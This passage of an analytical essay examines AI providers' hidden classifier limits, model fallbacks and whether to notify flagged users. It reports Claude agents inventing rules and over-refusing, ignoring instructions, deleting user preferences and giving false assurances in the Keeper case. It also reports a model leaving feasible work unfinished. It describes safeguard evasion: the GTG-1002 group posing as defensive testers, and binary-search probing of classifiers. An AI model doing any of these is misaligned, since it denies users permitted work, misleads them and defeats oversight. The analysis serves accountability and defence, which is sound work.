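Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% sounds negligible. But a research project can involve thousands of requests, and one bad answer in the wrong place can spoil a result. If the limits struck at random, the chance of at least one affected request in 1,000 would be

$$1-(1-0.0003)^{1000} \approx 26\%$$

Anthropic expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, because the classifier was designed to detect a particular kind of work. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected, since 0.03 divided by 0.1 is 0.3. If they sent ten times the average, the figure would be about 3%, which would still give each organisation about a 95% chance of at least one affected answer in 100 requests. Users could not check which group they were in, although a small group building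 training software was almost certain to be affected and someone planning a holiday faced practically no risk.

The concentration also makes the errors worse for research. Random errors tend to average out over many trials, but errors that depend on the subject of the request push the results in one direction. Suppose a team compares two ways of training a model and has Claude write the code for both. If only one method resembles frontier LLM development, only that code gets worse, and the team may report the classifier's effect as a difference between the methods. A team comparing how well Fable 5 and a rival model build pretraining systems would likewise underestimate Fable 5. If the fallback were visible, either team could set aside the affected runs and report how many there were.

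### Model switches at OpenAI

OpenAI had already faced milder versions of this dispute, over switching models rather than weakening them. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. When the routing began later that month, users who had picked GPT-4o noticed a change in the tone of some replies. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained on X that the system decides whether to switch models for each message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

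Users had to suspect a switch before they could ask about it, and a model's account of itself is not always reliable. OpenAI had a good reason to send a person in distress to a model it considered safer. Doing so didn't require hiding the switch, although a notice at such a moment needs careful wording. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, which ended the best-known form of the complaint but didn't settle whether a routed message should carry a label.

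The second dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. When OpenAI's systems rated a request as a possible cybersecurity risk, OpenAI sent it to the older GPT-5.2 instead. Its documentation described this, but its coding tools did not at first show a message when it happened, so a developer could unknowingly use the weaker model and blame the new one for the results. OpenAI then added messages to the tools and let affected developers regain access by verifying their identity. With the later GPT-5.6 models, messages about additional safety checks are visible from the start.

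In both cases OpenAI had announced the general practice first, as Anthropic had in its system card, but users were still angry when they discovered individual instances. The engineer can learn from a general announcement that a switch is possible, but she needs to know whether one happened to decide how far to trust the code in front of her.

### The accusations of November 2026

The June episode resurfaced in late November, when developers began posting that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes two of the complaints. In one, a developer known as Astropulse compared two models for generating pixel art. The one he had built with Claude still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean images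 after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored explicit instructions, slowed his training runs and built something different from what it had described.

This is a comparison of two projects, and many things besides sabotage could explain the difference between them. A model can write bad training code without anyone having limited it. But a hidden limit on training work would produce this kind of result, and Astropulse had no way to tell whether the model had been limited.

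The other complaint was better documented. Jake Kozloski, who runs the AI matchmaking company Keeper, published a timeline drawn from Claude's work logs, internal messages and code history. According to this timeline, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude on 20 October to keep every preference that members had stated about looks unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, helper agents working under Claude had labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and added skin tone. Two days later, Claude told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay, and a review agent recommended that a human decide, but another agent deleted them. Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. Someone who had asked for light skin and blue eyes lost both preferences.

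If the timeline is accurate, Claude acted against its instructions and gave its users false assurances. That is serious, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic set a limit. Dating preferences have nothing to do with frontier LLM development, and the logs as described contain no classifier decision. The claim of deliberate sabotage rests largely on an audit by Gemini 4 Neon, which Kozloski had told to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. A model given that question is likely to find something that fits. Confessions from Claude are weak evidence too. Clubic's *Claude saboterait-il volontairement certaines tâches ?* (2026) reports the view of Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, that models readily admit to mistakes when users pressure them, even when their decisions were sound.

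Edwin Arbus, who handles community communication at Anthropic, denied on 28 November that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. He attributed some of the complaints to overcaution. He said that during long tasks, Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses things it is allowed to do. Anthropic had seen this in its own work, including with Opus 5.5. Keeper's code history lists Opus 5.5 as a co-author of the change, and a rule that one agent invents and others inherit fits Arbus's description well.

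Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, also show how work can fail without sabotage. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* ("Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage users", 2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the model stopped without running the experiment in 63% of sessions on open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. A researcher who saw this behaviour and remembered what happened in June might easily suspect a hidden limit.

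On this evidence, Arbus's explanation is more likely than deliberate sabotage. But outsiders can't confirm it, because Anthropic holds the records that would show whether a limit was active. Arbus acknowledged that the hidden limits in June were a mistake and asked affected users to send their session identifiers so that staff could investigate. Infobae reports that Anthropic said it could use the identifiers to distinguish overcaution from any effect of the withdrawn limits. A provider that wants users to believe such a denial would do better to give them a record of every intervention in their own sessions. Users would still have to trust that an empty record was complete, but an omission would be a specific false statement that an employee or auditor could expose.

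### Limits trained into the model

Arbus's denial had a qualification. Anthropic had trained Fable 5.2 to perform close to Opus 5.5 in LLM research. According to iXBT, Anthropic wrote in its November description of the model that this training limits specific capabilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems, but should not harm ordinary programming, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research.

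In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that METR, which tests AI models, had examined an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. He thinks Anthropic may have weakened the model to stay below a threshold in its own safety policy. He is speculating about the motive, but the difference between the two versions is consistent with what Anthropic announced.

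A limit of this kind comes with the model and applies to every user without relying on a classifier. It is present in any test of the model, so an independent laboratory can measure it and publish the result. The hidden limits of June applied only when a request triggered a classifier, so a test that did not trigger it would have measured the full model.

A trained-in limit needs no notice in each conversation because no flag is involved. Before users choose the model, the provider should accurately describe which tasks the limit affects and roughly how much worse the model is at them. "Close to Opus 5.5" is a useful start because a researcher can check it by running both models on her own tasks. If Anthropic later released the stronger version but withheld it from some customers because of their flags, the limit would again target particular users, and Anthropic should tell them.

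## Deciding whether to tell the user when the flag has no visible effect

Suppose the security engineer asks for her exploit code and gets a good answer from the model she chose. An hour later, a slower classifier flags the session, and the provider keeps the log for an employee to read. Nothing on her screen changes. She can trust the code, so the main argument for telling her about a fallback doesn't apply here. But she doesn't know that the provider now suspects her, and if she is planning an attack, the provider may not want her to know.

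### Four policies

The least a provider can do is publish a general statement that it flags some sessions and that staff may read them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, for example, tells business customers that Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, or longer if its automated systems flag them, and that a small set of approved reviewers may read flagged content. It doesn't promise to tell a customer when this happens, although eligible organisations can add "access transparency audit logs".

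Under immediate notice, the provider messages the user as soon as the classifier flags a session. Under delayed notice, it waits for a set period or until it has reviewed the flag. A provider can also notify users only if it takes action, such as restricting the account. OpenAI's messages about additional safety checks work roughly this way, because they appear when a check delays or blocks an answer. OpenAI adds that seeing one does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

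| Policy | What a wrongly flagged user learns | What an offender learns |
|---|---|---|
| General statement only | That flags exist, but nothing about her own sessions | That someone may be watching |
| Immediate notice | Which session it was, while she still remembers it | Which request gave them away, in time to change it |
| Delayed notice | That the provider flagged her, weeks or months later | The same, after the provider has had time to investigate |
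| Notice only if a measure follows | Nothing, unless the provider acts on the flag | That the provider noticed, at the moment it acts |

### What users gain from notice

A flag with no visible effect can still count against the engineer later, for instance by contributing to OpenAI's account-wide extra checks. If she first hears of her flags when those checks begin, she has to explain weeks of old sessions from memory. The best argument for not telling her sooner is that she has nothing to contest until a flag has consequences. This is right as long as the provider then tells her about every earlier flag it counted, so that she knows what she is contesting.

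Notice also helps users decide what to share. Someone who knows that staff may read a session can leave out a client's name or a diagnosis. A general statement has the advantage that users can read it before they type anything. But the single classifier in the earlier example flagged only about half a percent of sessions, and few people will hold back in every conversation because of such a small risk. A microbiologist whose work keeps triggering the classifier learns from a personal notice that her own risk is much higher, so she can keep unpublished results out of her sessions. An offender can learn the same thing from a personal notice and move to another service.

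Like visible fallbacks, notices also let outsiders check on the provider. Published totals of sessions flagged, read and cleared would provide most of this accountability without alerting anyone, and a provider should publish them under any of the four policies. But the provider compiles those totals itself. People who receive notices can compare the totals with their own experience, and can show a regulator what kind of harmless session the classifier flags.

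### What notice costs

An offender who learns of an investigation can open a new account, switch to a model that runs on their own computer, or wipe a laptop that the police would have wanted. They can't wipe the provider's log, but the log covers only the part of the scheme that went through the assistant. The best reason to tell users anyway is that some people stop when they learn that someone is watching. A warning may be enough for a teenager who asks for malware out of curiosity, but a state intelligence agency will change accounts and carry on. The provider can rarely tell from a classifier score which kind of user it is dealing with.

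A notice about a request that the model answered also shows an attacker that a background check caught it, which a refusal doesn't reveal. The attacker can then keep rewording the request until the answer comes without a notice. Delaying notices greatly limits what attackers can learn this way. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit of information, so notices after each of 1,000 requests give an attacker up to 1,000 bits, while one monthly notice covering the whole account gives at most one. Attackers can partly get around this by using many accounts. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 would yield up to 24,000 bits a month.

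Notices can also cause needless alarm. At 1.9% precision, nearly all of them would go to people who had done nothing wrong, and who would not like reading that a company has connected them with "possible biological safety risk". Someone in the middle of an immigration case may worry far more than the engineer would. Careful wording can help, but the most reassuring thing a provider can write is that it looked at the session and found no violation, and it can't include that in an immediate notice.

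People also stop reading notices that come too often. If every exchange flagged by Anthropic's lightweight first-stage screen (about 5.5% of traffic) produced a notice, someone who sends 20 messages a day would get about one a day. At the complete system's refusal rate of 0.05%, the same person would get one about every 100 days. A provider can avoid most of this problem by notifying people only when the second stage confirms a flag, although a microbiologist might still get too many notices.

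### Wikipedia readers after June 2013

Monitoring can also affect people who never receive a notice, if they avoid lawful subjects because someone might be watching. Researchers call this a chilling effect. The best-known evidence is *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), which examines Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when the press revealed mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

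Penney took 48 English Wikipedia articles matching terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, over 81 million in total. Average monthly views fell from 2,775,709 before the revelations to 2,249,095 afterwards, or about 19%. Since traffic might have been changing anyway, he also fitted an interrupted time series, a model that allows a sudden jump and a change of slope at a known date:

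$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{time}_t + \beta_2\,\text{after}_t + \beta_3\,\text{months since}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the number of views in month $t$, $\beta_1$ is the existing monthly trend, $\beta_2$ is the immediate change in June 2013, $\beta_3$ is the change in trend after that month, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the unexplained remainder. Penney found an immediate drop of 995,085 views, over 30%. Two wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas, and with that article excluded the drop was just under 25%. The trend also reversed, from a gain of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092.

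Part of the drop was unrelated to terrorism, because traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% that June. That leaves about 10 percentage points that a chilling effect could explain. Penney also compared 30 of the articles, which survey participants had rated as more sensitive, with articles about domestic security agencies. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26% and views of the security articles by 19%, though the second fall was not statistically significant. Correcting for the similarity between consecutive months' traffic changed the figures to 25% and 7%. Views of articles about infrastructure fell by only 2%.

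These comparisons make a chilling effect plausible, but the design has weaknesses. Penney had no true control group, since the revelations reached everyone, and he counted page views rather than people. The reversal in the trend appears only when he leaves out the Hamas article. He also fitted the groups separately, and finding a significant drop in one group and an insignificant drop in another doesn't establish that the drops differ. The study later became evidence in a lawsuit that Wikipedia's parent foundation brought against the NSA. Penney defended the result (*Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, 2018), while Salzberg called the model "deeply flawed" and its combined results misleading (*Second Salzberg Declaration*, 2019).

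Even if the effect is real, Penney studied a government's spy programme, not a company's classifier, and did not study individual notices. The study is still relevant to the choice of policy because the surveillance was secret until the press revealed it. If Penney is right, secrecy only delayed the chilling effect. A provider that hides its flags to avoid alarming people risks the same outcome. Individual notices could strengthen the effect by reminding people of the monitoring, or weaken it by letting those who receive no notice assume they haven't been flagged. Penney's data are not enough to determine which.

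### Weighing notice against tipping off

The earlier example had 95 true flags and about 5,000 false ones. Let $b$ be the average benefit of notice to an innocent user, after subtracting any alarm it causes, and $c$ the average cost of tipping off one real offender. Notifying everyone at once is better than silence if

$$5{,}000\,b > 95\,c, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{c}{b} < \frac{5{,}000}{95} \approx 53$$

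Immediate notice is worthwhile unless the harm from tipping off one offender is more than about 53 times the benefit of notice to one innocent user. This limit is the number of false flags for each true one, which is $(1-P)/P$ for a precision of $P$.

Delay changes both sides. Suppose that a delayed notice keeps 80% of the benefit, because some users have forgotten the session, and leaves 10% of the tipping-off cost, because most investigations have finished. If notice is worth \$10 to an innocent user, the limits are as follows:

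| Precision | False flags per true flag | Immediate notice beats silence if tipping off costs less than | Delayed notice beats both if tipping off costs between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 53 | \$526 | \$117 and \$4,211 |
| 16% | 5.3 | \$53 | \$12 and \$421 |
| 78% | 0.28 | \$3 | \$0.62 and \$22 |

The cost of tipping off an offender is the harm they can do multiplied by how much the warning raises their chance of doing it. If precision is 1.9% and a warning raises that chance by five percentage points, a spam campaign that does \$1,000 of damage gives a cost of \$50, so the provider should notify the user at once. A \$20,000 fraud gives a cost of \$1,000, which favours delay.

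For catastrophic harm, the calculation can't settle whether to tell the user, because it depends on chances that nobody can estimate closely enough. If an attack would do \$10 billion of damage and the warning adds a one-in-a-million chance of it, the expected cost of the warning is \$10,000 and silence is better. But such attackers are rare. If one session in a million is harmful, instead of 100 in a million, there are over 5,000 false flags for each true one, and immediate notice is better despite the same \$10,000 cost. If the warning adds a one-in-a-thousand chance, silence is better at either rate. The provider therefore has to decide how much caution it owes to potential victims.

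The sum also leaves out people who give up when warned, for whom $c$ is negative. It assumes that notice is useful, although it may only worry a user who has no way to respond. It also counts innocent users only as a group. As precision improves, there are fewer of them and they count for less in the sum, but each has as much reason as before to want notice, and possibly more, because a provider that trusts its classifier is more likely to act on a flag.

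### Three laws that permit silence

Banks and investigators have faced this problem for decades. US law gives them three different answers.

The rule for banks is the strictest. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires a bank to report certain suspicious transactions of \$5,000 or more to the Treasury. Neither the bank nor its staff may disclose the report or anything that would reveal its existence. The ban has no end date, so a customer whom the bank wrongly suspected may never learn of the report. The rule also protects the bank from liability for not telling her. *Disclosure Prohibited*, from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, describes the same ban for money services businesses.

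When investigators obtain a customer's stored messages from an email or cloud company, some of their procedures require them to tell the customer. Section 2705 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code lets them delay for up to 90 days if there is reason to believe that notice may have one of five results:

- danger to someone's life or physical safety
- flight from prosecution
- destruction of evidence or tampering with it
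- intimidation of potential witnesses
- serious harm to the investigation in some other way, or undue delay of a trial

A judge decides on any delay in notifying the customer if investigators use a court order, while a supervising official can certify the reason in writing if they use a subpoena. Extensions can last up to 90 days each. When the delay ends, investigators must send the customer a copy of the request and tell her what the inquiry was about, that they delayed the notice and who authorised the delay.

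The same section allows a court to forbid the company to tell anyone, for as long as the court considers appropriate. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2019) warned that a journalist who was not a suspect might never learn that investigators had taken her emails. By then, a Justice Department policy had limited these orders, but it still allowed a delay of a year, or longer in "extraordinary circumstances". The *NDO Fairness Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would rewrite this part of the law.

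*Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, in the U.S. Code, requires the judge to notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days of its end. The notice gives the date of the order, the period it covered and whether investigators intercepted anything. The judge can postpone the notice for good cause, and can also have it sent to other people whom investigators overheard. Chief Judge Coffin held that the government must therefore tell the judge who those people were. In *United States v. Chun*, a judge thought the wiretap law would be unconstitutional without notice, at least to the people named in the order.

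*Public Law 95-511* (1978), which governs U.S. surveillance for foreign intelligence, requires notice when investigators start emergency surveillance and then fail to get a court order. But a judge can suspend the notice for 90 days if shown good cause, and must then drop it altogether if shown good cause again.

### What a company without a court can borrow

The banking rule is the weakest model for an AI provider, although it best suits one that wants to keep quiet. The law requires banks to stay silent, a government bureau receives their reports, and examiners check that they comply. A provider that stays silent about its own flag does so by choice, and the banking rule does not protect it from liability. The comparison is closer when the provider has reported someone to the police, a case a later section discusses.

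The two surveillance laws offer more guidance. Most usefully, they set a deadline for notice that applies unless someone acts to extend it. Investigators rarely feel that a case is finished, so a provider that promises notice "when appropriate" may never send it. A provider could also adopt most of the five reasons for delay and require an investigator to write down which one applies. Someone outside the investigating team should approve each extension. An employee in that role is less independent than a judge, so the provider should let an outside auditor read the decisions. A provider that delays a notice should disclose the delay in it.

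Wiretap law also makes the use of evidence depend on notice. Prosecutors normally can't use an intercepted conversation at trial unless each party received the court order and the application for it at least ten days earlier. A provider could similarly not count an old flag towards closing an account until the user has had a chance to respond to it, except when there is urgent danger.

The main difference from wiretaps is scale. A judge authorises wiretaps one at a time and needs probable cause, while the classifier in the example produces 5,095 flags in a million sessions. The provider can't write a justification for every notice, so notices should go out automatically and staff should have to justify only the delays.

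A reasonable rule would be to send nothing when an automated second check clears a flag and the provider discards it, because the general statement covers that case. If the provider keeps the session longer because of the flag, or a person reads it, the user should get notice within 90 days of the end of the review. With the two-stage check from the earlier example, about 590 sessions in a million would reach a reviewer. A user with 200 sessions a year would get a notice about once every eight years on average.

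This rule does better than the calculation above suggests, because after a review the provider can often tell innocent users from guilty ones, which the calculation doesn't take into account. The provider can then, at little risk, tell cleared users what happened, and confirmed offenders will usually learn of the flag when they are banned. Only open investigations still need secrecy. For a suspected biological weapon, the extensions might go on for years, but someone would have to justify each one.

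### The GTG-1002 investigation

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows how a provider can benefit from observing before it acts. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

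Anthropic would have learned little of this from a single flag. The group split its attacks into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and told Claude that the group worked for a cybersecurity company doing defensive tests. Much of the engineer's honest work would look the same. Anthropic needed to see many sessions together, and it spent ten days mapping the operation. An immediate notice after the first flag would have prompted the group to change its accounts and methods before Anthropic knew how many accounts there were.

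But Anthropic writes that it banned accounts "as they were identified", and it does not report leaving any known account open to watch it. During the same ten days, it notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Each ban would have alerted the group, and Anthropic evidently accepted this to stop the accounts it had found. Waiting would have harmed the victims. In one example from the report, Claude took two to six hours to get into a database, copy its contents and sort them by intelligence value. At that speed, a single account left open for ten days could do this at least 40 times.

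The case therefore supports waiting days or weeks to tell a suspect about a flag, and a 90-day limit would not have hindered Anthropic. It does not support indefinite silence towards people whose sessions an investigation clears. However, it is a single successful case that Anthropic chose to publish, and slower investigations may need extensions to that limit. The organisations under attack needed notice more urgently than any user did, and Anthropic told them while it was still looking for accounts.

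## What the notice and the assistant should say

When a classifier stops the security engineer's request for exploit code, a complete notice covers what happened to the request, which policy area it fell under, what triggered the classifier, whether the provider is accusing her of anything, how long the effect lasts and what she can do next. Attackers will see the same notice, so the provider has to weigh how much each part would help them against how much it would help her.

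### The parts of a notice

The notice should first state whether the provider blocked, delayed or rerouted the request, which gives away little when the refusal is already visible.

If the notice names the policy area, the engineer knows which rules to read and which verification scheme might help her. Most attackers already know what subject they are asking about, but some disguise it. If someone disguises a question about a toxin as one about cooking and the notice mentions biology, they learn that the disguise failed. They would have learned nearly as much from a refusal with no category, since providers rarely refuse real questions about cooking.

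The hardest decision is whether the notice should quote the text that triggered the flag. Suppose the engineer's prompt has 64 lines and one of them sets off the classifier. An attacker shown that line could reword it and try again, but anyone who can see refusals can find the line without help by repeatedly halving the prompt and testing which half contains it. This takes about $\log_2 n$ requests for a prompt of $n$ lines, so quoting the line saves an attacker about six requests here, and more if several lines together cause the flag, because halving then works badly.

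Honest users can run the same search, but they risk more than an attacker, who can use a disposable account. About half of the engineer's test prompts would contain the line and trigger new flags. OpenAI has warned that new risky activity can extend the extra checks on an account, so she could lengthen her own restriction by trying to understand it.

A reasonable compromise is to name the source of the triggering text, such as "the attached file" or "a web page the assistant read", without quoting it. An attacker could learn as much by removing the file and resending the request. The source may be all the engineer needs to know, because she may never have read the file. Sometimes the triggering text is somewhere the user can't see or change it. For example, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks requests for the model's internal reasoning, and the wording that triggers it can be in an operator's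 system prompt or a tool description. Telling the user to rephrase her request wouldn't help in that case.

The notice itself should explain that a flag is not a finding of wrongdoing, because many people will never open the help page. This explanation gives attackers no useful information. It is also accurate, since at the 1.9% precision in the earlier example, accusing flagged users of misuse would be wrong about 98% of the time.

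An end date lets the engineer decide whether to wait or move her work to another tool. An attacker can also use the date to decide how long to pause, but the misuse then stops for that long, and an attacker with spare accounts won't wait anyway. If the length of the restriction depends on later behaviour, the provider can give the date it will end if no new flags arrive.

Telling users how to report a mistake is harmless, but advice on rewording can help attackers. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests that people doing security work focus on a defensive outcome and omit exploit details they don't need. Attackers can easily claim a defensive purpose, as the GTG-1002 group did when it told Claude it was running defensive tests. Omitting exploit details makes the answer less useful for an attack, but that advice doesn't help the engineer, who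 needs the exploit.

### OpenAI's notices

OpenAI's older notice told users that their conversations had "multiple flags" for possible cybersecurity or biological safety risk. This identified the policy area and showed that the user's history mattered. But the notice also read like a record of misconduct, and it didn't identify the flagged sessions, give an end date or suggest a next step.

The newer notice begins "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time" and offers a faster, less capable model. It is calmer than the older notice and explains the delay, but it omits the policy area. It also attributes the checks to the current request, which was wrong when they applied to the whole account. An engineer who asked for a birthday poem after a week of penetration testing would have read that the poem needed a safety check, and she might have rewritten it. The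 older notice would have pointed her to her security work. OpenAI could have kept the calmer tone and told her that it was running extra checks on all her requests because of recent cybersecurity activity on her account.

The help page behind the notice has also become less informative. An earlier version explained what triggered the checks, how activity in the coding tool Codex could affect requests in ChatGPT, and why the period had no fixed length. The later version omits all of this but keeps the assurance that a notice does not by itself mean a violation. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI ended the account-level checks or only stopped describing them. It may have ended them, since OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, announced a plan to move to request-level checks in most cases.

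If a check fails, the user may see only "This content can't be shown", which covers only the outcome. A fuller notice appears in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A researcher reports leaving Codex to work overnight before a deadline, but Codex stopped with a message about taking "special care" with biological research that could pose security risks. The message added that eligible researchers could apply for Trusted Access, OpenAI's scheme for approved users. The researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same message.

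In the same thread, a virologist in Taiwan describes how OpenAI blocked a question about whether the acidity inside infected cells changes as a virus replicates. The virologist concluded that the system had reacted to the words "virus" and "replication", which may be right, but the notice gave no way to check. The virologist couldn't take the suggested next step either, because applying required an institutional account and the university didn't have one. These reports are unverified and come from people who were annoyed enough to post, but they show why a provider should check that the reader can take the step it recommends.

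A notice that arrives late also has to identify the session. The developer who complained in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* received a warning about a day after finishing an ordinary tool for exporting account records. A busy developer may have sent hundreds of requests by then. Someone apparently on OpenAI's staff replied that the request for more detail was useful feedback, but gave no timeline.

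### Anthropic's notices

Claude's apps are clearer about what happened and how long the effect lasts. After a fallback, they show a notice and a label, and they keep the model picker on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it.

Anthropic has also softened the explanation that it sends to operators' software. In June 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) gave an example that mentioned "restrictions on violative cyber content" and a block under the Usage Policy. Anthropic's current example reads, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The new wording describes a possible harm rather than an established violation, which is closer to what a classifier score can support. Anthropic's documentation adds that harmless security work can trigger the same category, but the example explanation,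 which is the text an end user is most likely to see, does not mention this.

None of these texts covers every part. A notice for the engineer could read:

> An automated check for cybersecurity risk stopped this answer. Your message, not an attached file, triggered the check. These checks sometimes stop legitimate work, and this is not a finding that you broke our rules. Your other conversations are not affected. You can edit the message, try another model or report a mistake.

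The provider would have to fill in each sentence from the record of the flag. If it doesn't know whether the message or the file triggered the classifier, it should leave out the sentence that says which one did.

### When an operator stands between them

If the engineer uses an operator's product, she depends on the operator to pass on what the provider sends. Anthropic sorts refusals into five categories: cybersecurity, biology, frontier LLM development, extraction of the model's reasoning, and a remainder called "general_harms". When a refusal fits none of them, the operator gets neither a category nor an explanation. Even when the operator gets both, they don't show whether the triggering text came from the user, a file or the operator's own instructions, so the operator can't tell her.

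An operator can also lose the signal by accident. A refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that counts only errors doesn't register it. If the classifier fired before the model wrote anything, the response contains no text, and a product that doesn't handle this case could show the user a blank space.

After a fallback, the response contains a marker that names both models and, in the current version, the category of the refusal. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model. Those answers carry no marker, because no model declined the requests. An operator that relies on the marker would label only the first answer from the weaker model, and the engineer would think she was back on the stronger one. The operator can avoid this by checking which model wrote each answer.

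OpenAI's arrangement depends on safety identifiers, the scrambled codes for end users mentioned earlier. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but doesn't require them. Because the code hides the person's name and email address, OpenAI can't use it to write to them. Only the operator can match the code to an account, so any warning has to reach the user through the operator.

According to OpenAI's *Webhook Events*, an operator can have its software notified when OpenAI issues a warning about an identifier or deactivates it. The notification contains only a case number, which the software uses to fetch the case. OpenAI's *Safety*, a reference page for developers, lists the case's fields: its number and date, the identifier, the type of notice ("warning" or "deactivation") and a reason, which can be empty. The case has no field for the request or session involved, although OpenAI's alerts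 about an agent's actions do include a request number. An operator that wanted to explain a warning to the engineer might have to search her whole history for the cause.

The case also has no field for how long a deactivation lasts, which varies. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary limits with a seven-day period. If the operator uses identifiers, OpenAI may cut off one user after human review and warnings; otherwise it may cut off the whole organisation. According to OpenAI's general guide to safety checks, irreversible blocks on individual identifiers currently apply to suspicious biology or chemistry.

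| Event | What the operator's software receives | What the end user sees if the operator adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays an answer for a check | An answer that starts late or not at all | A slow or missing answer |
| OpenAI warns about an identifier | A case with the identifier and perhaps a reason | Nothing |
| OpenAI deactivates an identifier | A similar case, and errors on later requests | A product that no longer works for her |
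| Anthropic refuses | A category and explanation, either of which can be empty | No answer, or one that breaks off |
| Anthropic falls back | Both models' names and the category | An ordinary answer |
| Anthropic sends a later request straight to the weaker model | The name of the model that answered | An ordinary answer |

OpenAI's guidance to operators is mostly about managing the problem. OpenAI suggests that they send warnings to their "investigation or support workflow" and show a loading spinner while a check delays an answer. For agent flags, however, it tells them to show the available error information to the user or whoever is responsible for the task.

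Operators sometimes have good reasons to filter these messages. A homework tutor for children needs different wording from a security tool, and an operator investigating fraud may not want to alert the suspect. These reasons justify adapting or delaying a notice, but not omitting it. The provider could write one sentence that suits almost any product and require operators to show it, or an equivalent, whenever a classifier blocks or reroutes an answer. It could also publish a harmless test phrase that always triggers a refusal, so that anyone could check whether an operator complies.

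A warning about an identifier matters even more to the user because it may be her last chance to explain herself before a block that OpenAI can't reverse. The operator should pass the warning on immediately unless it has a specific reason to suspect her.

### What research on explanations found

The closest evidence on whether explanations change behaviour comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove posts that break a forum's rules. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Moderators explained only some removals, so the researchers could compare what users did next. They sorted the explanations by topic and used regression models to relate them to users' later posts and removals.

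Users who had received explanations had lower odds of further removals. Explanations from human moderators did not reduce removals significantly more than those from bots. This is encouraging for AI providers, which would struggle to write thousands of notices by hand.

The study was observational, so it can't show that the explanations caused the improvement. Moderators may have explained more often to users who seemed willing to learn, and forums that explain removals may differ from others in ways the models didn't capture.

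The result also may not apply to classifiers. Many of the explanations taught newcomers a forum's customs, such as how to format a title, but a microbiologist whom a classifier keeps flagging by mistake has no custom to learn. Fewer removals are usually a good sign on Reddit, where anyone can read the posts that remain. Fewer flags after an explanation could mean either that users understood the rule or that attackers learned to disguise their requests, and a count of flags wouldn't show which.

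Explanations are also linked to how fair a decision seems. *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling, Gilbert and Bruckman, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of having a post removed. About 37% didn't understand why moderators had removed the post, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to expect to post again. This too is a correlation, and it covers only people who chose to answer.

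The closest research on AI assistants is about refusals in the model's own words. In *"As an AI language model, I cannot"*, Wester and colleagues (2024) asked participants to rate different styles of sample refusals. Participants found brief refusals without a reason more frustrating and less useful than the alternatives, and generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else the model could do. These ratings may not predict what people do after a real refusal. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of classifier notices that follows users' later behaviour.

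A provider could run one fairly easily. Suppose that 40% of users who get a bare notice trigger another flag within a month, and that a fuller notice reduces this to 35%. With the same formula and error rates as in the earlier comparison of models, detecting the difference would take

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.4(0.6)+0.35(0.65)]}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

users in each group. A large provider could find that many flagged users quickly. It would also have to give both notices to hired attackers and measure how soon each group broke through, because the fall in flags alone could come from better disguises.

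### What the assistant can know about a flag

A user who gets no notice, or a vague one, will often ask the assistant what happened. But the assistant may receive nothing from the classifier. If a review flags the session an hour after the last answer, the assistant could not have known about the flag when it wrote that answer.

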